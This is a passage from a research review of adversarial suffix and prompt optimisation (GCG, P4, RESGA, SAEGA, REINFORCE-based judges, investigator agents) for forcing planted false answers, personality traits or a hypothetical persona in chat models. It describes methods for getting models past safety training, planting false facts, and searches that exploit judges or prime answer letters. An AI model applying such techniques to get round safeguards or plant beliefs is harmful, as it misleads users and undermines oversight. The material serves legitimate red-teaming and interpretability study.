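Llama dropped the planted answer in more than four out of five cases. It sometimes wrote that its initial statement had been incorrect. The planted answer was still in its context, so any tendency Llama has to stick to its own earlier statements was usually too weak to make it repeat that answer.

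Llama can keep to a planted answer, since it usually did so with the instruction. The instruction may have lasted longer than the suffix because it asked for answers from the document in words that also apply to a later turn. It also asked for one-word answers, which would still leave Llama little room for a retraction the second time. The search had tested the suffix only with the question directly after it and the answer next. Ho and colleagues conclude that a suffix changes how the model weighs the document in the situations it was optimized for, rather than what it answers in general.

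They then tried to repair the failures by averaging the loss on the first answer with the loss on the second:

L = ½ (L₁ + L₂)

Here L₂ is the target loss when the user asks again, given the whole conversation so far. The test used items on which the original suffix had worked the first time the user asked but failed the second. A control search ran for the same 150 steps but optimized only the first answer.

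| Planted answer repeated | Items | Control, second time | Both turns, second time | Control, third time | Both turns, third time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 48 | 0.146 | 0.958 | 0.083 | 0.938 |
| Mistral | 38 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.553 | 0.737 |
| Gemma | 25 | 0.400 | 0.960 | 0.400 | 0.920 |

The control is important because all of these items had failed before, so some would recover by luck in any new search. On Mistral, about half did. On Llama, the control kept seven of the 48 planted answers and the search on both turns kept 46, so luck and extra effort can't explain the difference. The original suffixes had failed because nothing in the objective rewarded a lasting answer, and 20 tokens were enough to produce one.

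The effect also lasted into the third turn, which wasn't part of the objective. But the user's message there was identical to the one before, so the suffix may only work for a repeated question. The repaired suffixes were not tested with a change of subject, a challenge from the user or a related question in a later turn.

### Differences between the models

A suffix that carries over to related questions may not survive a repeat of the original question, and vice versa. On Gemma, the one-question suffix carried over to 77% of the related questions but survived a repeat of the original only 32% of the time. On Mistral, the figures were 41% and 88%. If both results came from the model accepting the fact, we would expect the two rates to rise and fall together.

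The comparison between models is loose because each model had its own set of stubborn facts. The related questions also came from only 20 passages per model, while the repeated questions covered most of the items. The first-answer success rates varied little across random seeds for the search, but the other results come from single runs. Another run might noticeably change Mistral's 0.411, but it would be unlikely to close the gap between 1.000 and 0.174 on Llama.

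The behavior's persistence on Mistral is also hard to interpret. The model may have accepted more of the passage's claims, or it may just tend to repeat its previous answer. The behavior persisted about as well after the plain instruction as after the suffix, which suggests that at least part of the persistence comes from the model rather than the suffix.

### From a planted fact to a persona

Ho and colleagues did not test personas, and a persona like Edgar could be easier or harder to sustain than the BBC answer. A planted fact contradicts what the model learned in training, so each new question is another chance for it to return to the correct answer. If that conflict is what makes Llama return to Apple, Edgar might last longer than the BBC answer did, because hating mornings doesn't contradict any fact about the world. But Llama could also revert to the Assistant persona.

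The effect also depended heavily on the passage, which stayed in the conversation and stated the planted fact. In the controls, the suffix achieved little without it. A suffix that forces "My name is Edgar" after a plain question has no such text to accompany it. Even if the model keeps giving the name, nothing in the conversation describes Edgar's opinions. A closer parallel would be a description of Edgar that the model normally declines to act out, followed by a suffix that makes it comply.

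Related questions would also be harder to score for a persona than for a factual claim. If the BBC develops macOS, the company behind macOS is in the United Kingdom, and any other country is wrong. A persona's name, or even a dislike of mornings, doesn't determine other answers as strictly. Edgar might love breakfast or skip it, and either could fit his character.

Even so, the results limit what we can infer from a forced first answer. Suffixes that worked almost every time on the original question worked between 16% and 77% of the time on related questions, and between 17% and 88% of the time when the user asked again. Even if a search makes a model nearly certain to say "My name is Edgar", its next reply is at least that uncertain. Ho and colleagues asked the related questions only in the first turn, so they did not test the suffixes on new questions in later turns, which a persona would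 have to handle.

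## Can a suffix search produce a personality trait?

A planted fact has one right answer that a search can use as its target string, but the target is less obvious for a personality trait, which can show up in many different answers. *P4* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used sample answers as targets. It optimized one suffix each for neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood), extraversion and agreeableness. The suffix goes after a question such as "What is your opinion of Atlanta?", and the model should then answer like a person with that trait.

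The sample answers come from PersonalityEdit, a dataset that Mao, Wang and colleagues created with GPT-4 in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (2023). They asked GPT-4 to act as a person with a characteristic linked to a trait, such as depression for neuroticism, and give its opinion on 2,000 topics. On the French city of Arras, it wrote that "sometimes even beautiful places don't manage to bring happiness". Each trait has 1,600 answers for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing.

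### How P4 works

For each trait and model, the search goes as follows:

1. Put a self-description, such as "As a neurotic person", at the start of each sample answer. The result is the target string for that question.
2. Cut the vocabulary from about 32,000 tokens to the 4,096 that help most when added to a question on their own.
3. Run GCG's search for several prompts, with its usual settings, on batches of 25 questions for 1,000 steps.

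Step 3 takes 1,000 × 512 × 25 = 12.8 million evaluations for one suffix.

Step 2 scores each token v by how much it lowers the target loss on a sample of questions x:

score(v) = average of [L(x) − L(x, v)]

Here L(x) is the loss with no suffix, and L(x, v) is the loss with v as the only suffix token. If adding "extravert" lowers the average loss from 60 to 55, its score is 5. Keeping more than 4,096 tokens slowed the search without significantly improving accuracy. If the targets already begin by naming the trait during pruning, tokens that resemble the trait's name should get some of the highest scores. The paper's illustration of a pruned vocabulary includes "Neuroticism".

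Zhang and colleagues added the self-description because they found full answers hard to optimize directly. A suffix can't do much to make the model mention traffic in a gloomy answer about Atlanta and hype in one about Coldplay, and most of the loss comes from words like these. The search can make a shared opening more likely on every question at once. Zhang and colleagues also expected the first words to set the tone for the rest of the answer, much as Zou and colleagues did with their agreeable openings.

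### The results

The tests covered four chat models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters: TinyLlama, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B-Chat. A classifier trained on PersonalityEdit labeled each answer with one of the three traits, and accuracy is the share of answers that got the intended label. GPT-4 also rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched a list of adjectives for the trait, such as "friendly" and "talkative" for extraversion.

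| Method | Accuracy, four models | Accuracy, three larger models | GPT-4 rating, three larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.351 | 0.35 | 3.85 |
| Request to open with the self-description | 0.541 | 0.61 | 4.25 |
| Three sample answers in the prompt | – | 0.66 | 4.21 |
| P4 suffix | 0.779 | 0.83 | 4.43 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.97 | 0.96 | 4.19 |

The last two columns, and the first figure for fine-tuning, are averages of the published scores for each trait. The paper's abstract gives P4's accuracy as 79.9%, but the individual scores average 78%. Zhang and colleagues didn't try sample answers on TinyLlama because they considered it too weak to learn from them. They average P4's scores over four models but the sample answers' scores over only the other three, so their figures understate P4's lead.

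P4 had the highest accuracy of the prompting methods in all but one of the twelve combinations of model and trait. The exception was extraversion on Vicuna-7B, where sample answers reached 0.73 and P4 reached 0.65. A suffix optimized on a Llama 2 model and then used on Vicuna-7B scored 0.72, so the search on Vicuna had failed to find a better suffix that existed.

The plain instruction averaged 0.351 accuracy, barely above the one third expected from a model that ignores it. Such a model would give the same answer whichever of the three traits it was asked for, so the classifier's label for that answer would be right for one trait and wrong for the other two. On Vicuna-7B the plain instruction averaged 0.24, which is worse than if the model had ignored it.

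Zhang and colleagues' instruction, "Respond with an extraversion personality", may have scored low partly because it is oddly worded. On Llama-2-7B-Chat it averaged 39%, while P4 averaged 83%. Mao and colleagues got 68.5% on the same model with their own prompt. The two studies trained separate classifiers and may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a better-written request would close much of the gap.

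### What the classifier measures

The classifier has no label for an answer that shows none of the three traits, so it must label even a flat statement that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia as neurotic, extraverted or agreeable. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can only tell these three traits apart, and that they lack a good way to measure other aspects of personality in a model's answers.

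The classifier's labels also differ sharply from GPT-4's ratings. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the classifier labeled 22% of answers as extraverted with the plain instruction and 91% with P4, while GPT-4's extraversion rating went from 4.84 to 4.76. That rating was already near the maximum before anyone optimized a suffix. Perhaps the classifier learned the style in which GPT-4 writes extraverted answers, and missed extraversion in Llama's style unless the answer stated it explicitly.

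For neuroticism, the two measures agree better. On Vicuna-7B, accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.97 and GPT-4's rating from 2.75 to 4.20, so the suffix probably did change the answers. GPT-4's ratings may understate such changes. Mao and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rate 30 pairs of answers from before and after a personality edit. The average rating rose by 1.17 points when people rated the answers and by 0.63 when GPT-4 did.

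The opening of an answer could distort both measures. If an answer begins "As an extraverted person", a classifier or a judge could score it on those words and ignore the rest. Zhang and colleagues don't mention removing the opening before scoring. They attribute a slight drop in the variety of the answers to their "rigid start", so at least that measurement must have included it. The classifier learned from sample answers that don't generally announce a trait, so it is unclear how strongly it would react to one that does. Scoring the answers again without their first sentence would show how much the scores depend on it.

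### What the suffixes contain

The paper prints twelve optimized suffixes, one for each model and trait. Each contains all or part of the trait's name, or something close to it, such as "neurotagon", "Extraver" or "agreeistic". Several also contain words from the opening, such as "As", "Being" and "person", or words about how to answer, such as "Begin" and "prefix". The suffixes look like garbled versions of the request to open with a self-description.

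That request is therefore the best comparison for judging what the search added. It scored 0.541, compared with 0.779 for P4. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models not always following the request. If so, the suffix mainly made the announcement more reliable, and the rest of the effect came from the models continuing from it.

Prefilling the answer with "As an extraverted person", without a suffix, would have tested this, but Zhang and colleagues did not include that comparison. If the prefilled answers had scored as well as P4's, this would have shown that the suffix did nothing beyond producing the opening.

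To see which tokens the suffix made more likely, they took the token the model chose with the suffix at each point in an answer and looked up its rank without the suffix, given the same preceding text. A rank below the top three counted as a shift. Among the shifted tokens related to personality, the most common were the traits' names, which suggests that the announcement accounts for much of the effect. But they left unrelated tokens out of the display and don't report where in the answers the shifts occurred. If many came after the opening, the suffix was still influencing the model after the announcement.

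The suffixes also had some effect on models that the search had not used. Those found with Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 0.63 on the 13-billion-parameter version and 0.776 on GPT-4, which could presumably recognize "#Extraversion" among the symbols as a hint. But on GPT-4 the plain instruction scored 0.873 and sample answers scored 0.97.

### From announcing a trait to having it

The test questions asked for opinions on topics not used in the search, so the effect did generalize across topics. But every question had the same form as those in training. A model could answer all of them by announcing a trait and adding a sentence or two in a matching tone. None gave the model a task in which an anxious person would behave differently from a calm one.

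In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe as an application to multi-turn dialogue, they took existing conversations, used a separate model to predict which of four emotions would suit the next reply, and added a suffix for that emotion. GPT-4 chose the reply produced with the suffix considerably more often than the model's ordinary reply. But its instructions were muddled: the researchers first asked which reply fitted the emotion better, then told it to name the "less harmful" one. The experiment also doesn't test whether a trait lasts, because the model never had to keep up an emotion, let alone a personality, over several replies of its own.

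There is some evidence that a model can describe itself as having a trait without acting on it. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve chat models personality questionnaires and behavioral tasks. In one task, the model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion. Prompts that described an agreeable persona strongly raised the models' self-rated agreeableness, but had no detectable effect on how often they switched to the user's side (coefficient = 0.03, p = 0.67).

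Han and colleagues expected an effect because agreeable people tend to conform more. A model could play an agreeable character who politely sticks to an answer, so this one task doesn't show that the persona was empty. But the pattern extended beyond this task. Without a persona prompt, only about 24% of the links they tested between a self-rated trait and a behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that for some traits, higher self-ratings went with less of the corresponding behavior. P4's opening is a kind of self-rating, so these results are a reason not to count it as evidence of the trait.

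The same question is easier to study with languages, because software can tell whether an answer is in German. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, used GCG to search for suffixes that make a model open with the German for "Here is my answer in German:". With these suffixes, 36.7% of Gemma-2-2B's answers to 30 English questions were in German, compared with 83.3% of Qwen3-1.7B's. When the search instead targeted activations associated with German answers, the figures were 86.7% and 96.7%.

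Akar tried only one announcement and doesn't report how often the models produced it. Gemma may have produced the announcement and then answered in English, or the search may have failed to force the announcement. Either way, targeting the announcement produced German answers less reliably than targeting the activations.

### Moving activations away from a trait

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) also target activations in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*. They introduce two methods, RESGA and SAEGA, which search for a short prompt that moves a model's activations away from what they call a persona. The personas they study are tendencies that developers would like to remove: sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion), hallucination (here, choosing false answers to factual questions) and a preference for short-term rewards.

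Both methods begin with examples that show the tendency and examples that don't. RESGA averages the activations at one layer for each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction v. SAEGA builds v from the features of a sparse autoencoder, using the 20 features whose average activity differs most between the two sets. The search then looks for a prompt t that maximizes

f(t) = −(e(t) · v) / ‖e(t)‖

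where e(t) is the activation at the last token and ‖e(t)‖ is its length. Dividing by the length means that only the activation's direction matters. If v is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) gives f = −0.6. Turning it to (0, 5) raises f to 0, and turning it further to (−3, 4) raises f to 0.6.

The rest of the search follows the method of Thompson and colleagues, which keeps a population of prompts with different penalties for gibberish. Saini and colleagues ran the search for 1,000 iterations with 100 prompts of eight tokens each. They appended every candidate to a changing batch of training questions, so a prompt had to work on many questions to be kept.

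All three tests use multiple-choice questions, and the model doesn't write an answer. Saini and colleagues compare the probabilities of the possible answers and count how often the undesirable one has the highest probability. The table gives averages calculated from the published results for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

| Undesirable answers | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Short-term reward |
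|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 80.2% | 51.5% | 55.7% |
| Handwritten prompt | 74.2% | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| GCG on the answer probabilities | 62.7% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| ProTeGi | 60.8% | 44.5% | 37.0% |
| RESGA | 54.4% | 45.9% | 37.2% |
| SAEGA | 56.8% | 45.6% | 36.8% |

RESGA and SAEGA had better averages than GCG on every task. ProTeGi, which has GPT-4o criticize and rewrite the prompt in ordinary language, did about as well as RESGA and SAEGA on two of the three tasks. Their largest advantage over GCG was on sycophancy, and it came from Llama and Qwen. On Gemma, GCG did best, reducing sycophantic answers to 58.7%, compared with 62.7% for RESGA and 70.7% for SAEGA. The abstract's headline figure, a fall from 79.24% to 49.90%, matches SAEGA's average for Llama and Qwen without Gemma.

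Saini and colleagues also used validation questions to compare prompts and to measure their final results. If they used the same questions for both, the results will look somewhat better than they would on new ones, because a search that produces many prompts will include a few that do well by luck.

### Does the activation target explain the gain?

Saini and colleagues replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. When they used a random direction instead of v, sycophancy stayed close to its level without any prompt, and hallucination on Gemma rose from 58% to 85%. When they chose token swaps at random instead of using the gradient, the results were also worse than RESGA's in every case. So the search needed both a meaningful direction and the gradient.

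The third replacement mattered most for the choice of objective. It replaced the activation target with the task loss, which depends on the probabilities of the answers. The results match GCG's to the second decimal in all nine combinations of task and model. These must be one set of runs reported under two names, so the ablation adds no evidence to the comparison with GCG. It is also unclear which optimizer produced the numbers. If it was standard GCG, which follows one prompt rather than a hundred, some of the difference may come from the optimizer rather than the activation target.

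### Priming the answer letter

Saini and colleagues found that some prompts, particularly RESGA's, lowered the sycophancy score by making the model more likely to answer "B", whatever "B" stood for. The sycophantic answer in the questions was often labeled "(A)", and these prompts contained the letter of the other answer. Saini and colleagues attribute the effect to copying by induction heads.

They contrast this with SAEGA, whose prompts made words such as "However" and "But" more likely on the sycophancy questions and "Agree" less likely. They interpret this as a mode of critical evaluation. But their printed example of a SAEGA prompt for short-term reward on Llama contains a garbled "Answer" followed by a colon and the letter B. Llama's score on that task, 31.5%, was SAEGA's best result. The printed prompt may not be the one that produced that score, but letter priming clearly occurred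 with SAEGA as well as RESGA.

A score near 50% on sycophancy is hard to interpret for the same reason. Saini and colleagues call it perfect neutralization, because the model then sides with the user no more often than against. A model would score 50% if it had firm opinions that half of the users happened to share, if it picked answers at random, or if it always answered "B" and the sycophantic answer was "B" half the time. If the sycophantic answer was usually "A", a prompt could lower the score to 50% by pushing the model only part of the way toward "B".

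Saini and colleagues themselves describe the behavior under SAEGA as "statistically indistinguishable from random choice". A model that had become more honest should give the same answer to users with opposite opinions, even with the answer letters swapped. They did not report testing this.

Some searches started from a readable sentence instead of random tokens. One such sentence, about the importance of correcting misconceptions respectfully, left the error rate at 71%. The search dropped "respectfully", put the word "question" in front, and reduced the sentence to a fragment about correcting misconceptions being essential. The rate fell to 52%. The advice hardly changed, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than its meaning.

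### A named character

RESGA and SAEGA weaken a tendency, which is different from giving a model a character with its own tendencies. No study from 2026 seems to have optimized tokens toward a named character. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) improves descriptions of personas for creative writing, but it doesn't search over tokens. Its "gradients" are comments in ordinary language that a model uses to rewrite the description.

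RESGA could be adapted to look for Edgar. We would collect replies from Edgar and from the usual Assistant, compute the direction between them, and search for a prompt that moves the activations toward Edgar instead of away. Testing whether the prompt produces Edgar would need more care than finding it. If the test asked whether the model prefers (A) mornings or (B) evenings, a prompt containing the letter "B" could pass without producing Edgar's personality.

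## What could replace a fixed string as the target?

Other objectives reward something closer to a character than a fixed string does, but each has its own loopholes.

### Avoiding a list of phrases

One of these loopholes led to Llama 2's refusals in Shakespearean English. No single sentence means "not refusing", so Geiping and colleagues gave the search a list of standard refusals to make unlikely. For a request x, a suffix s and refusals r₁ to rₘ, we can write an objective of this kind as

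minimize log p(r₁ | x, s) + … + log p(rₘ | x, s)

One reply began "Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible for me to promote". This is a refusal, but the objective didn't penalize it because its wording wasn't on the list.

Suppose a model gives one of the listed refusals 95% of the time. If a suffix changes each of them to "Nay, I shall not", the rate of listed refusals falls to zero, but the model still refuses 95% of the time. A search for Edgar that only penalized phrases such as "As an AI assistant" and "How can I help you today?" could fail in the same way, and might produce the usual Assistant with a different greeting.

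Phrase lists are also unreliable for measuring results. In Akar's thesis, a check for refusal phrases counted roughly twice as many successes as a classifier that assessed what each reply did.

### Many replies in place of one

Another option is to make many different replies likely at once. With k sample replies y₁ to yₖ, the objective is their average loss, with each reply's loss summed over its tokens:

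L(s) = −(1/k) [log p(y₁ | x, s) + … + log p(yₖ | x, s)]

A 20-token suffix has room for "My name is Edgar" but not for 100 replies of 50 tokens each. To make all the replies more likely, it has to raise the probability of something they have in common. That could be Edgar's outlook or a shared opening, as with the self-descriptions in P4.

The source of the sample replies matters too, since P4's loss also depended on how well a model reproduced GPT-4's phrasing. We can avoid this by giving the model itself a description c of Edgar and sampling its replies. We can then measure the distance between its replies under the description and under the suffix, as Melamed and colleagues did for their evil twins:

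D(s) = average of [log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x, s)], over replies y sampled with c

The suffix doesn't affect the first term, so minimizing D is the same as minimizing L on these replies. Unlike L, D has a known value for a perfect match, which is zero.

D is harder to interpret when it is above zero. A suffix could make the model reply exactly as the described Edgar half of the time and as the usual Assistant the other half. Each of Edgar's replies would then be at least half as likely as under the description, so D would be at most log 2, or about 0.69. A suffix that made the model play Edgar every time, but in different words, could easily have a D above 0.69.

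The distance also depends on how well the model plays Edgar when asked. If the description produces a caricature who says "ugh" in every sentence, a perfect suffix will produce the same caricature. Since somebody has to write the description first, a search with this objective can't find a character nobody has thought of.

It also takes a lot of compute. If GCG scored each of its 512 swaps on 100 replies, one step would take 51,200 evaluations for a single question. Geiping and colleagues found a related objective moderately hard to optimize when they searched for tokens that could stand in for a person's name.

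### A judge's score

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, let the model write its own replies during the search and had a judge, which is another language model, score them. The aim is the highest expected score:

maximize J(s) = E[R(y)], with y sampled from p(y | x, s)

R(y) is the judge's score for reply y, between 0 and 1. If the score is an accurate probability that the reply shows the behavior, J is the probability that the model shows it.

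REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, makes it possible to use gradients even though the model samples its tokens. Once the model has written a reply, that reply is a fixed string, and its log-probability has a gradient. The method weights these gradients by the scores:

∇J = E[R(y) ∇ log p(y | x, s)]

To reduce the noise from using only a few samples, Geisler and colleagues subtract the average score of the other replies from each score. Here is an invented example with four replies to "How was your morning?", scored for grumpiness:

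| Reply | Score | Average of the others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about the birds | 0.9 | 0.10 | +0.80 |
| Calls the morning fine, if early | 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Explains that an AI has no mornings | 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| Offers to help | 0.0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

The search then looks for swaps that make the complaint more likely and the other replies less likely. The usual fixed-string search is a special case, in which the only reply is the target string and its score is always 1.

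If all four replies scored zero, their weights would be zero too, and the search would have no signal to follow. Geisler and colleagues therefore calculate the averages as if one more reply had scored 0.1, which pushes the search away from replies that are all equally bad. They also add replies they expect to score well, because random samples would rarely show an unusual behavior. Each step uses up to four replies: an example chosen in advance, a random sample, the greedy reply, and the most likely successful reply found so far. Because these replies aren't a fair sample, the search doesn't optimize J exactly.

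Geisler and colleagues call the fixed-string objective inconsistent because a lower loss doesn't always mean more of the intended behavior, so even a perfect optimizer could fail to produce it. On all five models they tested, GCG got past safety training more often with the judge's score as its target than with a fixed opening.

The choice among tested swaps mattered more than the gradient used to propose them. A search that proposed swaps at random and used the new objective only to choose among them still did much better than standard GCG. This fits the earlier finding that an optimizer can work fairly well with random numbers in place of the gradient.

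To see how much the objective matters, imagine three suffixes for Edgar. With suffix A, the model always gives its name as Edgar and then continues as the Assistant. With B, it replies exactly as the described Edgar half of the time and as the Assistant otherwise. With C, it always replies as Edgar but in its own words. The numbers are invented, except that the distance for B follows from the calculation above:

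| | Loss on "My name is Edgar" | Distance from the described Edgar | Expected grumpiness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.05 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Suffix B | 1.9 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Suffix C | 1.6 | 8 | 0.90 |

Each objective selects a different suffix. Only the judge's score selects the one under which the model is always Edgar, and it does so only if the judge is right.

### How a search can satisfy a judge

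Neural classifiers had already proved easy to fool in the ARCA experiments. Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic errors of this kind in a random selection of replies, but the same judge guided the GCG search and scored its results, so the search could have benefited from the judge's mistakes. A second optimizer, which used different judges for the search and the final scores, also did better with the new objective on all five models, though only slightly on one. The gain therefore can't all come from the quirks of one judge.

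Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, used another judge and found a different limitation. As a GCG search progressed, the model refused less often, but its other replies hardly became more likely to show the intended behavior. They expected this when the target was a fixed opening, because that rewards only the start of a reply. But they saw a very similar pattern with Geisler and colleagues' objective, which rewards the behavior itself, and couldn't explain why. A search for Edgar might likewise suppress the Assistant's usual reply without making the new reply any more like Edgar.

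Judge scores also tend to give little indication of whether the search is making progress. The judge that Geisler and colleagues used rarely gave a score between the extremes, so a nearly correct reply scored about the same as a completely wrong one. They partly solved this by also scoring the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply. During the search, they scored only the first reply, and at most 128 tokens of it. For a persona, we would have to average the scores over many questions and later turns, which would multiply the computation needed.

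The search already takes a lot of computation. Beyer and colleagues found that one GCG step took as much computation as sampling 92 more replies of 256 tokens each, and one step with the judge-based objective took as much as sampling 392. At those rates, 500 steps would take as much computation as 46,000 replies with GCG and 196,000 with the judge. Before starting such a search for Edgar, it would make sense to sample a few thousand replies to ordinary prompts and check whether he appears.

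### A wider spread of replies

Beyer and colleagues also tested an objective that needs neither a target nor a judge during the search. It makes the first token of the reply as unpredictable as possible, by maximizing its entropy:

H(s) = −Σ p(v | x, s) log p(v | x, s), summed over the allowed first tokens v

The probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 over the allowed tokens, which exclude control tokens such as the one that ends a text. If the model starts with one token 97% of the time and with three others 1% of the time each, the entropy is 0.17. If all four are equally likely, it is 1.39.

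Raising the sampling temperature also makes replies more varied, but it adds randomness at every token, so the text soon becomes incoherent. The entropy objective changes only how the reply starts, and the model then continues normally. When Beyer and colleagues applied it to more tokens, the results didn't improve and were sometimes incoherent.

The entropy objective makes sense only when many replies are sampled per prompt. Beyer and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if any sampled reply showed the behavior. With one reply per prompt, the objective did worse than a fixed opening after a full search, but with 50 it did about as well on three of the four models.

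Counting the best of 50 replies is reasonable for finding rare failures, but a persona has to show in most replies. The entropy objective could therefore help us notice an unfamiliar character, but it wouldn't establish that the model sustains it. It could also fail to produce one, because the Assistant can continue from many different first tokens, such as "Well", "Hmm" and "Good". If one reply in 200 came from another character, 50 samples would have only a 22% chance of including it, and a person or a judge would still have to recognize it.

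### Activations as the target

RESGA and SAEGA search for prompts that move activations away from an unwanted tendency. Akar's method, ActGCG, searches for a suffix that reproduces the effect of a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. To get a vector for answering in German, Akar subtracted the average activations for English questions and answers from the average for German ones.

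The method first runs the model on a question without a suffix, adds the vector at the template tokens between the question and the reply, and records the resulting activations t. It then uses GCG to find a suffix whose own activations a are as close to them as possible:

L(s) = Σ ‖a(s) − t‖², summed over four layers and the template tokens

These tokens are the same for every question and come just before the reply, so the target doesn't depend on how the answer is worded. Once the search is over, using the suffix also doesn't require access to the model's activations.

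A suffix found this way can't be expected to do much better than the vector it imitates. On Gemma-2-2B, adding the vector directly produced German answers to 27 of 30 English questions, and the optimized suffixes produced them for 26.

Akar also tried soft prompts, which use continuous vectors in place of real tokens. The table gives the share of German answers at two strengths of the steering vector.

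| Model and strength | Real tokens | Continuous vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 1.0 | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 2.0 | 87% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 1.0 | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 2.0 | 97% | 70% |

At the lower strength, continuous vectors did much better on Gemma, so a large part of the difficulty there came from restricting the search to real tokens. At the higher strength, Qwen returned empty answers to some questions, probably because the vector was too strong. When Akar replaced the optimized vectors with the nearest real tokens, none of the answers were in German.

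For the other behavior in the thesis, suffixes could closely match the target activations and still fail to produce the behavior. The German experiments also show that the loss doesn't fully predict how often the behavior appears. Akar optimized one suffix on 20 questions, and Gemma-2-2B then answered 73% of 30 new questions in German. In another run, GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, and the share rose to 97%, although the final loss was about the same.

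The rewritten suffix also worked on every new question with the larger Gemma-2-9B, whereas the original had worked on only 5% of the questions it was optimized on. Perhaps the rewritten suffix was just a request for German, which any capable model would understand. Akar also started some searches from "Please answer in German", with much the same results as starting from filler tokens. But the thesis doesn't report a success rate for that sentence without a search, so we can't tell whether the search improved on it.

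For Edgar, the steering vector could come from the difference between his replies and the Assistant's. The search wouldn't have to force any particular sentence. But the vector would also capture any other differences between the two sets of replies, such as length or the word "Edgar". The objective covers only the moment before the first reply, so it doesn't reward a suffix for keeping Edgar in the conversation after that.

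### Models that write the prompts

Li and colleagues' investigator agents replace the token search with a trained model. The investigator reads a target, either an exact string or a description of a behavior, and writes a prompt that should make another model produce it. For a target string y, training raises the average of

log p(y | x) − β₁ log q(x | y) + β₂ log p(x)

over the prompts x that the investigator writes. The first term rewards prompts that make the target likely. In the second, q(x | y) is the investigator's own probability of writing x, so this term rewards variety. The third rewards prompts that are likely as ordinary text.

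Training has three stages:

1. The target model continues a million passages of web text, and the investigator learns to guess each passage from its continuation.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each new target and learns to prefer those that make the target more likely.
3. It repeats the second stage several times, with a penalty for prompts that earlier rounds would have written.

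The third stage exists because the second often produced only one kind of prompt, "repeat after me" followed by the target. With the penalty, later rounds produced other kinds. For a phrase about magic, one prompt introduced a quotation from J. K. Rowling and ended just before the phrase. With 25 prompts per target, the combined rounds also made the targets more likely than the second stage alone did.

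When the target is a described behavior, the investigator starts with a reply that a judge accepts and works backward to a prompt. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 3,600 false claims, such as that red capes anger bulls, and 3,804 descriptions of behavior from a manual of mental disorders. They counted a target as elicited if at least one of 25 prompts worked.

| Share of targets elicited | False claims | Described behaviors |
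|---|---|---|
| After the first stage of training | 82% | 76% |
| After all stages | 85% | 81% |

Most of the success therefore came from learning to guess prompts from replies, and the later stages added only a few points. The shares are high partly because each target had 25 attempts. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, about 6% would be enough to elicit 81% of the targets.

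Training the investigator takes far more computation than one GCG search, but the trained investigator can write prompts for new targets in seconds. It also doesn't need gradients from the target model, only the model's replies and probabilities.

### Readable prompts and ordinary use

How often users see a reply y depends both on how likely each prompt is and on what the model does with it:

p(y) = Σ p(x) p(y | x), summed over all prompts x

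Suppose a 20-token string of fragments has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰ as ordinary text and always makes the model write "My name is Edgar", while a readable prompt has a probability of 10⁻²⁵ and produces the sentence one time in 100. The readable prompt contributes 10⁻²⁷ to the total probability of the sentence, which is 10⁶³ times as much as the fragments contribute, even though it usually fails.

With β₁ and β₂ both set to 1, the ideal investigator would generate each prompt with probability proportional to this contribution. *BayesPO* and *BayesPrompt* sample from the same kind of distribution, one target at a time. In the web-text experiment, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, so prompts that were unlikely as text were penalized much less than they would be with both at 1. The term p(x) also measures how likely a prompt is under the model, which may differ from how likely people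 are to type it.

When a prompt is readable, a person can still check whether the reply it produced is evidence of a false belief. For the claim about red capes, the investigator asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. Llama replied that the cape's color stimulates the bull's instinct to charge. A curious person might ask the same question, so this mistake could matter in ordinary use. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the prompt was a first-person story told by someone who had been bitten, and the model continued it. The judge accepted the reply, but writing fiction about vampires isn't evidence of a false belief.

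The prompts for described behaviors had a similar weakness. When the target behavior was being unable to throw anything away, one investigator supplied a passage about keeping old receipts and asked the model to rewrite it from the perspective of someone with that problem. The reply sounded like such a person, but the Assistant was only doing a rewriting task. This is much like copying the target string, except that the prompt supplies a character instead of a sentence. We might never have noticed the rewriting request if the prompt had been a string of fragments.

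Li and colleagues also report that some prompts exploited the judge, and that too many rounds of training in the second stage could make the investigator write gibberish. An investigator may also miss behaviors whose triggers are unrelated to the reply. For example, if developers had made broken coffee machines the trigger for Edgar, an investigator that read his complaints would probably ask about mornings instead.

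The experiments covered only one prompt and one reply. A request to rewrite a paragraph in Edgar's voice would pass such a test, even if the Assistant returned as soon as the user asked about something else.

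## How can a test tell a persona from a forced sentence?

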